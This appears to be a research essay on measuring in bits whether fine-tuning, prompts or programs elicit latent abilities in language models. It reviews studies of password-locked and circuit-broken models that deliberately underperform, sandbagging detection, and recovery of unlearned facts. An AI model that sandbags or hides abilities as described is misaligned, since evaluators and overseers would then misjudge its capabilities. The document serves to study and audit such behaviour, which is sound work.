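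EDL can exceed 1 bit more often when the model is overconfident. If the model gives the correct answer to each yes-or-no question a probability of only 0.01, encoding each label with its predictions takes 6.6 bits. One example might be enough to make the model reverse its answers, and EDL would then be about 6.6 bits. Most of this comes from the model's mistaken confidence, since an observer who thought "yes" and "no" equally likely would have needed just 1 bit to send the same label.

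One example can elicit a capability even when its label carries few bits. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", where the expected response might be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the model considers the three kinds of response equally likely, one example supplies 1.6 bits and shows which kind is expected. The same choice comes up in every later question, so the model saves about 1,600 bits over 1,000 questions. This is possible because the frozen weights already contain the arithmetic.

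*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports large gains without any training when a small model improves its response by asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions. Each reply supplies exactly one bit. On standard benchmarks, ten replies per problem recovered between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models, but at that rate a test of 500 problems takes 5,000 bits. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possible answers, which might be enough to communicate a short numerical answer outright. The gain therefore does not by itself show that the small model could have solved the problems.

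The choice of question in a single example can also carry information. EDL leaves this information out because the sender and receiver already share the inputs. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules has one question to which it alone answers "yes". Someone who knows the correct rule can send that question with the label "yes". If the receiver knows that the sender always does this, all 10 bits come from the choice of question, because the label is predictable. Researchers who search a dataset for the single example that works best should therefore add the bits needed to identify that example to the EDL.

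### Why small adapters fall behind

The third proposed signature is the EDL per trained parameter at which an adapter starts to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter under elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter under teaching.

They explain both thresholds by capacity, arguing that performance suffers when a task requires more information than the adapter's parameters can hold. This is plausible for teaching. LoRA adapters can usually store at least 2 bits per parameter, and Tan and colleagues found this even for rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5. Ordinary training is unlikely to fill an adapter perfectly, so one that has to store more than 1 bit of useful information per parameter may well be running out of room. Thinking Machines likewise reports that LoRA has enough capacity for typical post-training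 datasets but underperforms on very large ones, which exceed what its parameters can store.

The lower threshold cannot have the same cause. At the rates that Tan and colleagues measured, an adapter with a million parameters can store at least 2 million bits, yet under elicitation it would fall behind when EDL reached 10,000 to 100,000 bits, at most 5% of its capacity. Even their attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 0.53 bits per parameter, more than five times the 0.1 bits per parameter at the top of the elicitation range.

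EDL counts only information that helps on new questions, so it does not show how much of the adapter's remaining capacity holds details about the training examples. Such details can fill that capacity when supervised fine-tuning uses long answers with a lot of irrelevant wording. But the adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on addition used only a tiny part of its capacity for them, so learning a simple task does not necessarily fill an adapter.

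A better explanation may be that the adapter lacks control over the frozen model. Bringing out an ability might take only 500 bits but require changes in many places, which an adapter with few parameters cannot make. If the adapter needed 10,000 parameters to make those changes, it would start to fall behind at 500/10,000 = 0.05 bits per parameter, with nearly all its capacity unused. This would fit *Quantifying Elicitation*, where recovering nearly all of the performance gap took thousands of trained parameters.

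If so, the lower threshold is closer to an intrinsic dimension than to a storage limit, and it should depend on which directions the adapter can move in. Morris and colleagues recovered much of the gap on maths tests with only 13 trained numbers by using directions taken from the frozen weights. Researchers could test this explanation by making an adapter memorise random tokens while it learns the task. A small amount of random data would noticeably reduce task performance if storage were the bottleneck, whereas the adapter should have plenty of room for both if the bottleneck were control.

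The thresholds could still help distinguish elicitation from teaching, even if they have different causes. An evaluator would train adapters of several sizes and compare each with full fine-tuning. An adapter that matched full fine-tuning at 0.5 bits per parameter would suggest teaching, while one that did worse than full fine-tuning at 0.05 would suggest elicitation. But the adapter's design would have to match the one used to establish the thresholds, since attention-only and MLP adapters of the same size differ greatly in capacity. Donoway and colleagues regard the thresholds' exact values and the reason for them as open questions.

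So far, EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so there are no labels whose code lengths an evaluator could add up. EDL therefore cannot be calculated for the 13-number update or the training run on a single maths problem. In a version for reinforcement learning, the sender might transmit the mark for each answer, while the receiver generates the same answers from a shared random seed. They would also need to agree on how to predict each mark, because a language model gives probabilities for the tokens in its answer but not for whether the answer is right.

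## Tests on models whose hidden ability is known

Researchers can hide an ability in a model and then check whether a low EDL or a short program means that the ability was latent, which nobody can check on an ordinary model.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the mathematics experiments, a DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at competition problems. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which the researchers put at both ends of the prompt. They put a wrong password in 80% of the examples of weak behaviour, so that the model would not treat any odd sentence as the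 password.

The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password. The model's score with the password shows that the ability is there and how high the score should go without it.

This fits their definition, under which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes the model show it. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

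The hidden abilities were easy to restore with supervised fine-tuning. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming, competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) and code critiques, in which the model explains what is wrong with a program. On these tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the researchers, said in a talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, that eight examples restored most of the performance on MATH. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, took a few hundred examples.

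The quality of the demonstrations limited the result more than their number did. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it received. On code critiques, even good reference answers left a large gap, apparently because the model could not imitate them well, while answers from the strong model closed the gap. A score that stops rising as the dataset grows may therefore still be well below what the model can do.

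Training on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve others. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and 512 demonstrations from one raised its score on the other. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. On MMLU, transfer varied by subject and was roughly as strong when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

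Programming demonstrations contain no solutions to competition maths problems, so the restored mathematical ability must have come almost entirely from the frozen weights. This is stronger evidence than the use of only a few examples, though programming and mathematics share some reasoning skills.

### An estimate in bits

No published study appears to have measured EDL or program length on password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues do not report the length of their demonstrations, so the figures below are estimates. They assume 300 tokens for a maths solution and one bit per token, the rate Thinking Machines uses. An MMLU label picks one of four options, so it carries at most 2 bits.

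| What the experimenter supplies | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The password | 49 characters × 8 bits | 392 |
| 8 maths demonstrations | 8 × 300 tokens × 1 bit | about 2,400 |
| 300 MMLU labels | 300 × 2 bits | at most 600 |

If both assumptions about the maths solutions are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the second figure could be as low as 600 bits or as high as 9,600. The researchers also used test scores to choose among three training lengths, which adds 1.6 bits.

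MMLU needed dozens of times as many examples as mathematics, but it may have needed fewer bits of information. Roger and Greenblatt suggest in a post about the experiments that MMLU needed many demonstrations because a classification label carries only a few bits.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the locked model assigns the weak behaviour a million times the probability of the strong one, which is a preference of about 20 bits. If a 300-token solution takes 300 bits under the strong behaviour and 400 under the weak one, a single solution provides 100 bits of evidence for the strong behaviour, five times the preference. If the correct MMLU option has probability 0.6 under the strong behaviour and 0.3 under the weak one, each label provides only 1 bit, so it takes about 20 labels to offset the preference. Gradient descent does not follow this calculation exactly, and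 the real MMLU experiment took hundreds of labels, but it did take more labels than solutions, as the calculation suggests.

The password also gives a low upper bound on the conditional complexity of the locked task before anyone starts searching. A program that adds the password to every prompt reaches the full score by construction, and apart from a little code it is only about 400 bits longer than one that runs the model without it. An evaluator could run a search for short programs without giving it the password and see how close it comes to this bound. The demonstrations took perhaps six times as many bits as the password, and most of those bits probably concerned the wording of the solutions.

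### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models using only right-or-wrong marks. In expert iteration, one of their methods, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers. They did this 50 times, so the model received 32,000 marks, or at most 32,000 bits.

Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the model almost never produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. Training recovered the hidden ability more easily when the locked model imitated a stronger model. Reinforcement learning could not find good answers for a model trained to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution unless the prompt contained the password.

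These failures are informative because the model was known to have the ability. An evaluator who did not know about the password might have concluded from 32,000 graded attempts that the model could not do the mathematics, even though a handful of demonstrations would have shown that it could. A failed reinforcement-learning run is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent if the model rarely succeeds at the start. Training on a few demonstrations of middling quality before reinforcement learning often helped, because it gave the model some successes to build on.

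### A more robust lock

A password lock trained on outputs may leave the model's internal processing largely unchanged. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore compared ordinary password-locked models with models made by circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking starts from a password-locked model and trains its internal activations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

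Hofstätter and colleagues tried prompting, activation steering (changing the model's activations while it runs) and fine-tuning:

| Task and lock | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, password-locked | worked | failed | worked |
| Multiple choice, circuit-broken | worked | failed | worked |
| Programming, circuit-broken | failed | failed | worked |

Combining techniques gave better results, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can use it. Training a model not to refuse requests also worked on the programming task. This training needs no correct programs, so it supplies almost no information about programming.

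The two multiple-choice rows suggest that the lock matters less when an answer is a single letter. In programming, the model has to sustain the strong behaviour for hundreds of tokens, and a prompt may not be enough to make it do so. A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot program.

Steering may have failed because of the particular method used. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that an intervention on activations can do as well as fine-tuning. "Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming. The method needs only about 40 pairs of recordings, each with one from the model answering honestly and one from the model underperforming. But for password-locked models, the honest recordings come from runs with the password. An auditor would not have those recordings, and they may contain far more information about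 the lock than 40 ordinary examples would.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* avoids this by writing the first words of the model's answer for it, which partly restores the ability, and using the resulting activations as the honest example. This requires neither the password nor demonstrations. An evaluator who counts the bits in an intervention on activations should ask where the reference activations came from, as they should for the directions in a subspace.

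### Facts left out of the training

The transfer from programming to mathematics leaves some doubt, because practice at programming might really improve mathematical ability. Deeb and Roger (2024) removed this doubt in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts unrelated to each other.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. An unlearned model may stop giving the answers while its weights still contain them. Deeb and Roger split the suppressed facts at random into five groups of 157, trained the unlearned model on four groups (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth. Training the model on the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980 gives it no information about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, but it may undo a general tendency to withhold dates.

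The argument can be written in terms of information. Let T be the training facts and V the test facts. Everything the retrained model gets right about V must come from the unlearned weights or from T, so

I(V; answers) ≤ I(V; T) + I(V; weights | T)

The first term on the right is the information that the training facts give about the test facts. If the facts are independent, this term is zero, and any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from the weights. The intervention then supplies no information about the answers it is tested on, whereas other interventions supply few bits about the task. The only exception is that Deeb and Roger chose the best of six learning rates and six stopping points by their score on V, which adds at most log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits.

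The tests mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to give the facts a low probability while preserving its other knowledge, RMU disrupts its activations on the targeted subjects, and the third method trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and a set of questions about cybersecurity and biology. The model had learned all these facts in pre-training, and retraining recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on them.

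Like the d90 cut-off, this percentage includes credit for guessing. If the original model scored 80% on these four-option questions, guessing alone would count as 31% recovery, and 88% recovery would be 83% of the original model's gain over guessing. The calculation does account for answer format, because Deeb and Roger retrained the original model in the same way before making the comparison.

### Known presence and known absence

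Historical dates are plausibly independent of one another, but this isn't certain. Deeb and Roger therefore also invented people with random birth years, so that no person's birth year could help a model predict another's. When they trained a model that had never seen these birth years on four-fifths of them, the highest score they could get on the remaining fifth was 31.2%. This is close to guessing, so the training facts supplied almost nothing about the facts held out.

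They also built a case in which the model certainly still held the facts. They taught it the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays but keep others. The birthdays must have survived in the first half, since the suppression didn't change those layers. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

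This recovery can be converted into bits. At 83% accuracy on four equally likely options, the answers carry at least

2 − H(0.83) − 0.17 log₂ 3 ≈ 1.07 bits

per fact, where H is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome. For 157 test facts, that is about 168 bits. The same formula gives less than 6 bits at 35% accuracy. Retraining therefore made more than 160 bits of knowledge available without supplying any of it, apart from the few bits in the choice of settings.

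In the ordinary experiment on random birthdays, without the frozen layers, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored 90%, 35% recovery would be a score of 31.5%, about the same as the model that had never seen the birthdays, so those two methods may have erased the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so facts learned that way may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training. They warn that tests using only fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

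A failed recovery does not prove that the facts are gone. A model could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the facts after searching more widely for good training settings.

The method also works only for facts. To test whether a model can program, an evaluator would need two sets of programming problems where practice on one would not help with the other, and such sets seem very hard to build. Deeb and Roger discarded skill-based questions from their cybersecurity set for this reason.

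### Does artificial hiding resemble natural latency?

Even a measure that passes all these tests may miss an ability that pre-training left unused, because the tests use only abilities that researchers have locked.

A password-locked model has already learned to give strong answers and only has to stop applying the rule that suppresses them. An ordinary pre-trained model may have the knowledge and reasoning steps for a task without ever having combined them. Greenblatt and colleagues say the hidden behaviour may be less "salient" in realistic models, meaning less readily available as an alternative to what the model does now. Because the password is short, a few hundred bits are guaranteed to be enough to release a locked ability, but they may not be enough for a naturally latent one.

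There is some evidence that almost any further training can loosen a lock made by fine-tuning. In two of the four tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly improved its performance, although those answers demonstrated only the weak behaviour. The improvement was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, so it does not explain the main results.

To see how much the fine-tuning mattered, the researchers trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task first and received the lock afterwards, while others had the lock from the first step of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. But both groups had practised correct answers with the password, so the experiment tests how deeply the lock is trained in and provides little evidence about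 abilities that a model has never practised.

Naturally latent abilities might also be easier to elicit in one respect. Roger and Greenblatt note that a model with no tendency to underperform may generalise very widely from good demonstrations in a few areas, as happens when developers train models to be helpful. But they expect good answers to be much less salient in such models than in password-locked ones.

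*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on an easily unlocked model may show only that the lock was weak. But a stronger lock can damage the ability itself, in which case failure to restore it does not show a flaw in the method. The paper checks for this damage by looking for the correct solution in the model's written reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used password locks on Llama-3.3-70B and compared the locked model's scores with and without the password to the original model's score. The difference between the original model's score and the locked model's score with the password shows how much ability the locking process destroyed.

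Researchers could imitate natural latency more closely without deliberately hiding an ability. They could pre-train two small models on nearly the same text, omitting everything relevant to one skill from the second model's text, and never show either model the test's question format. They would then know which model had the relevant knowledge, and could measure the EDL of each on the same demonstrations. The pre-teaching experiments in *Bits That Count* come closest to this design, though teaching a skill directly probably makes it more salient than pre-training would.

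## Whether bits should decide what counts as latent

Once an evaluator has measured an intervention in bits, the natural rule is to call a gain latent if the intervention supplied few bits compared with the bits of correct answers it added on unseen questions.

Test scores are enough to apply this rule roughly. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the model's answers to a test. For each question, the sender states whether the model's answer is right and, if it is wrong, sends the right one. If the model scores s and sending a right answer takes a bits, the cost per question is

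L(s) = H(s) + a(1 − s)

where H(s) is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome. An intervention of b bits that raises the score from s₀ to s₁ saves L(s₀) − L(s₁) bits on every new question, so it pays for itself after

m = b / (L(s₀) − L(s₁))

questions. The smaller m is, the stronger the case that the answers came from the frozen weights. The table applies the formula to four results, counting a GSM8K answer as 7 bits.

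| Intervention | Bits supplied | Score | Bits saved per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on other people's birthdays | 5.2 | 35 → 83 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 13-number update, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 208 | 76 → 91 | 1.4 | 150 |
| Short program, Olmo3-32B | 1,400 | 30 → 72 | 3.0 | 470 |
| Lengthening that program | 1.2 million | 72 → 78 | 0.5 | 2.2 million |

The first three break even within a test of ordinary size, such as GSM8K's 1,319 problems. The fourth would need far more problems than any such test contains, so the last six points do not count as latent under this rule. The result for the 13-number update depends heavily on its disputed baseline. If the untrained model scored 88.2%, the update breaks even only after about 735 problems.

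The rule compares the intervention with a list of the answers, but there may be a shorter way to supply them. On the test where the longest option is always right, a one-sentence hint would take no more bits than the list after perhaps 50 questions, even though the model had never encountered that pattern. Random birthdays have no such shortcut. Leonid Levin proved a general version of this in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984. If x contains no information about y, no amount of processing x will produce any. For independent facts, the rule is therefore close to a proof. Answers to maths problems follow from the questions, so there the rule assumes that no short program could work them out without the model.

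### The same comparison for memorised text

Researchers already use a rule of this kind to decide whether a model has memorised a text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio as the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly:

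ACR = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

A text from the training data counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The search for a short prompt starts with five random tokens, which an optimiser replaces to try to make the model produce the text. After a success, the search repeats with one token fewer, and after a failure, with five more. It may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one.

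The method can find text that a model no longer gives when asked but can still produce, which is the textual counterpart of a latent ability. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this unlearning, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still brought out a considerable share of them.

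With Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, compared with 11% of their paraphrases. None of the random token sequences did, nor did any sentence from news articles published after training. The result for random sequences was almost guaranteed. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and each prompt produces only one output, so shorter prompts can produce at most about 1 in 50,000 of the sequences of a given length. The news sentences are a more informative control because a language model can partly predict them.

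Counting tokens makes this test more lenient than it looks. A freely chosen Pythia token can carry 15.6 bits, while a token of ordinary English might carry about 3 for a good language model. A 20-token sentence would then contain 60 bits, which could fit in a four-token prompt. The ratio of text tokens to prompt tokens would therefore have to exceed about 5 to show that the weights supplied part of the text, and the famous quotations averaged 1.17. The prompts probably carry much less information than they could, since otherwise the news sentences would have been compressible too. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds, such as the ratio achieved by an ordinary compression program, and far fewer texts pass those.

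They also mention that their definition handles the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" badly. The prompt is only a handful of tokens and the output is a couple of thousand, but the model works out the sequence instead of recalling it. The researchers leave such cases aside because they are interested in copyright. For latent abilities, however, a short instruction that starts a long computation is one of the main difficulties.

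### Why bits and not parameters

An evaluator can use bits to compare interventions that she can't compare by counting parameters. A prompt has no trained parameters, and a set of demonstrations may be used to train all of a model's parameters, but she can measure either in bits and compare it with a 13-number update. She can also add the bits for choosing a random seed or a learning rate to the same total.

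Combining several numbers into one also lowers the parameter count. Writing the 13 16-bit numbers one after another as a single 208-bit number would reduce the count from 13 to 1, but the recipient would get the same update and the number of bits would stay at 208. Conversely, the adapters and trained prompts with matched parameter counts differed in capacity by a factor of 17.

Parameter counts are still worth reporting because they are easy to check and roughly indicate how many places in the model had to change. But an evaluator can't use them to determine where the ability came from.

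### Short programs that start long computations

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess without any human games. Its training program contains the rules and a learning algorithm, both short. After thousands of hours of self-play on specialised chips, a network that began with random weights played better than any human. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard theories of information imply AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although its weights hold megabytes of information about chess. Under the break-even rule, superhuman chess would count as latent in a random network.

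Language models raise the same problem, since reinforcement learning can use a lot of computation while supplying few bits. The run on the single wind problem could be repeated from fewer than 200 bits, but the model sampled 1.9 million answers during it. Training might have produced some of the abilities the model had at the end.

One solution is to charge for computing time. Levin's measure, usually written Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

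Kt = min { length(P) + log₂ time(P) }

*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives this formula and notes that it extends to programs that take a second string as input. For a frozen model, that string would be the weights.

The logarithm comes from Levin's search, a method of searching for programs that *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes. The search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the time. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after about 2ˡ × t steps of the whole search, the logarithm of which is l + log₂ t. Adding one bit to the program's length lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time.

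Levin's measure would add only 83 bits for 10²⁵ operations, the amount of computation Finzi and colleagues equate with training Llama 3 70B. Self-play on that scale would therefore still count as a small intervention. Counting computation this way makes sense for somebody searching blindly for a program, but it does not remove the chess objection.

A fixed time limit deals with the objection better. If the limit is too short for self-play, the intervention has to supply the chess player as finished weights, which take megabytes. But someone must choose the limit in advance, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes. The same gain can take millions of bits if the limit allows just enough time to load an adapter and answer the questions, but a few thousand if it allows a week of training.

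Finzi and colleagues observed such a change in an experiment with cellular automata. The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. They trained models to predict the row many steps ahead under rule 54, which produces complicated moving patterns. When compute was limited, the best models predicted the final row directly, and the amount of structure they had to learn grew with compute. Above a certain amount of compute, models that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the description length suddenly fell. The length of the best solution depended on how much compute the model could use, even though the rule and the prediction task stayed the same.

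### What a bounded observer can learn

The same researchers propose epiplexity as a measure of what such an observer can learn. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises the MDL sum, which is the program's own length plus the expected code length of the data. Epiplexity, or learnable structure, is the length of that program. The remaining code length is what looks random to anyone with that much computing time.

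One experiment compared three automata on rows of 64 cells, with 48 steps between input and target. Rule 15 was easy to predict and contained little structure. Rule 30 looked like noise, and the models learned nothing from it. Rule 54 had high epiplexity, and the models kept improving as they trained. All three rules take 8 bits to name and the same number of steps to run, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much a model can learn from its output.

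Epiplexity describes what AlphaZero gained better than program length does, but it isn't yet a test for latent ability. It counts all structure, including structure that doesn't help with the evaluator's task. The researchers define a version that conditions on an existing model, and they mention a pre-trained language model as a possible choice, but they haven't tried it. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, which is close to what EDL already measures in fine-tuning.

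A time limit also misses some short interventions that clearly teach the model something. Suppose the answers to a million yes-or-no questions come from a pseudorandom generator with a secret 256-bit key. Without the key, nobody can do noticeably better than guess. An intervention that contains the key and the generator is short, calculates every answer quickly, and raises the score from 50% to 100%, even though the frozen model contained no information about the key. Finzi and colleagues show that the output of such generators is simple when measured by program length, even with a penalty for running time, although it is random to every realistic observer.

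The most convincing reply to both examples is to run a control, in which the same short intervention, with the same amount of computing, is applied to a model known to lack the ability. If the control model improves as much, the gain did not depend on anything special in the original model's weights. Both examples fit this case, since AlphaZero's program works on a network with random weights and the key works on any model that can run the generator. If the control model improves much less, computing time alone cannot explain the original model's gain.

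### Why a large number of bits proves little

Measured lengths are only upper bounds, and this limits what an evaluator can show in principle as well as in practice. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any particular string needs a program longer than L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. The same argument should apply to task complexity, at least for tasks with a computable list of right answers, so an evaluator cannot expect to prove that a particular ability needs a million bits.

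With a time limit, she could in principle run every program shorter than b bits. But there are about 10¹⁸ programs of up to 60 bits, and real interventions are much longer.

An evaluator can still collect evidence that an intervention taught the model an ability. If her search recovers a password-locked ability with 2,000 bits but needs 10 million for the target ability, the target was probably either absent or much harder to reach. This comparison is weaker the less the two abilities resemble each other. The argument is stronger for random facts, because an intervention has to supply all the information that the model lacks. But it requires knowing that the facts were absent, which is usually what the evaluator wants to find out.

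### Bits spent on the answer format

The break-even rule can give a correct verdict and still mislead an evaluator when an intervention only fixes the format of answers. A model might solve 60% of a set of maths problems but score only 30%, because it writes half of its right answers in places the marking program doesn't check. A 100-bit instruction about the format raises the score to 60% and, at 7 bits per answer, breaks even after 50 questions. The rule correctly implies that the model could already solve these problems. But the evaluator would be wrong to report 30 points of hidden mathematical ability, because a more lenient marking program would have raised the score by the same amount without any intervention.

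Suppose she trains the model with another 5,000 bits, and the score rises to 70%. This second step breaks even after 6,300 questions. If she reports only the total, 5,100 bits for a rise from 30% to 70%, the break-even point is 1,800 questions, which is wrong for both steps. She should first give the model the format, or mark its answers leniently, and then calculate the break-even point separately for each further step.

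### Combining skills the model already has

A model might translate well from Hungarian and solve algebra problems in English, but fail at algebra problems in Hungarian. The instruction "translate first, then solve" could be enough to fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues would say that the model had the ability, because the prompt is reasonable and teaches neither Hungarian nor algebra.

This conclusion is harder to accept for longer plans. If a model has 1,000 separate skills, naming three of them in order takes about 30 bits. There are a billion such sequences, and every useful one would count as a latent ability. A plan with ten steps still takes only about 100 bits, but finding the plan may be the hard part of the task. A chemistry student who has mastered every technique in a laboratory may not know which ten to use, or in what order, to make a new compound. A short list of the steps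 would teach her something valuable.

The number of bits in a plan gives some information about how hard it is to find. Somebody who tries 30-bit plans blindly needs at most about a billion attempts, which might be feasible if a computer can check each one quickly. A 100-bit plan could take about 10³⁰ attempts, so the searcher needs good guesses or outside help. An evaluator can test each skill the plan needs separately, and then give the model a fixed number of attempts to find the plan on its own. If the model has all the skills but does not find the plan, "within reach of a short instruction" is a more accurate description than "latent". The difference may not matter much to a developer worried about misuse, since somebody else can supply the instruction.

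### Where to draw the line

Nobody has derived a number of bits below which a gain is latent, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report a whole curve. The break-even rule replaces this problem with another, since the evaluator has to decide how many questions are too many.

The measurements are also too imprecise to support an exact threshold. In the program-length experiments, the script for LoRA takes 8,376 bits and the script for a prompt takes 3,704, so with a cut-off at 5,000 bits, no LoRA adapter could count as a small intervention, not even one with 13 numbers. Estimates of the same quantity can also disagree. When Finzi and colleagues measured the structure in their datasets with two codes, one estimate was typically several times the other, although the two codes mostly ranked the datasets in the same order.

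Most decisions don't need an exact threshold, though. In the table at the start of this section, the break-even points of the short program and its extension differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, so a fivefold error would not change how anybody reads them. Comparisons between two models or two abilities, measured in the same way, are also more reliable than a single number. When a developer needs a yes or no, for instance about publishing weights, it can choose a threshold for that decision before it sees the results. The threshold will depend on how much harm the ability could do, so it is a policy choice and cannot be derived from information theory.

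### What a misuser has to pay for

The number of bits is a poor guide to what misusing a model would cost someone in data, skilled people and computing. The largest dataset in the program-length experiments had about 3×10⁷ bits, or less than 4 megabytes, and anyone can download a public dataset of that size in seconds. A 200-bit update, however, might take thousands of training runs to find. Donoway and colleagues make the related point that if a small amount of information is enough to unlock a broad capability, computing may be the main barrier that remains.

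Bits matter more when the information is scarce. Buying more chips won't reveal a random birthday, and some dangerous tasks may depend on details that only a few specialists know. Rewards can also be expensive. A right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit, so if each mark required a $1,000 laboratory experiment, getting 1,000 bits this way would cost at least a million dollars. A computer can mark a maths problem right or wrong for almost nothing. An evaluator should therefore report how many bits there are, where they would come from and what they would cost.

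A short intervention is easy to copy, so only the first person has to spend compute finding it, while everyone who uses it has to spend compute running it. A single compute figure would not show this difference.

### What an evaluator could report

Instead of a verdict, an evaluator could report four results for each task:

- a curve of the best score found against the bits supplied, starting from a model that already knows the answer format;
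- the computing it took to find each intervention, and separately the computing it takes to use it;
- the score of a weaker checkpoint with the same number of bits and the same computing;
- the score after training on shuffled labels.

Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth, the running time of a program close to the shortest one, likewise keeps time separate from length.

The table below uses invented figures to show why the curve is not enough. The score rises from 30% to 65% with 1,000 bits on all three tasks.

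| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With 1,000 bits | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| With 100,000 bits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Computing to find the 1,000 bits (GPU-hours) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing to use them (GPU-hours) | 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| Weaker checkpoint before | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Weaker checkpoint with 1,000 bits | 33 | 62 | 36 |
| Shuffled labels, 1,000 bits | 31 | 30 | 61 |

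On Task A, the intervention takes little compute and does little for the weaker checkpoint, and the gain depends on real labels. An evaluator would expect this pattern from a latent ability. On Task B, the weaker checkpoint gains almost as much as the stronger one, and using the intervention takes 3,000 GPU-hours. The long computation probably supplies most of the ability, as self-play did for AlphaZero. On Task C, shuffled labels work nearly as well as real ones, so the gain apparently comes from something that any training on these questions changes, such as answer length. The evaluator should look for a simpler baseline before she attributes the gain to a hidden skill.

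For reinforcement learning, random rewards can replace shuffled labels. Both controls need care. A model that is already confident can lose accuracy when it trains on wrong labels, which would make the real labels look more useful than they are.

The weaker checkpoint is the hardest part to choose. It should be able to parse the questions and follow the answer format but lack the ability being tested. A network with random weights can't do the first two. An earlier checkpoint of the same model is usually the best candidate, but it may differ in many other ways, including how easily it learns from a few examples. If only the final weights are available, the evaluator can use a smaller model from the same family, although its size then becomes another possible explanation. Without such a control, she could still report the curve and the compute used, but she couldn't tell whether a gain from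 few bits came from a latent ability or from a short rule that was new to the model.
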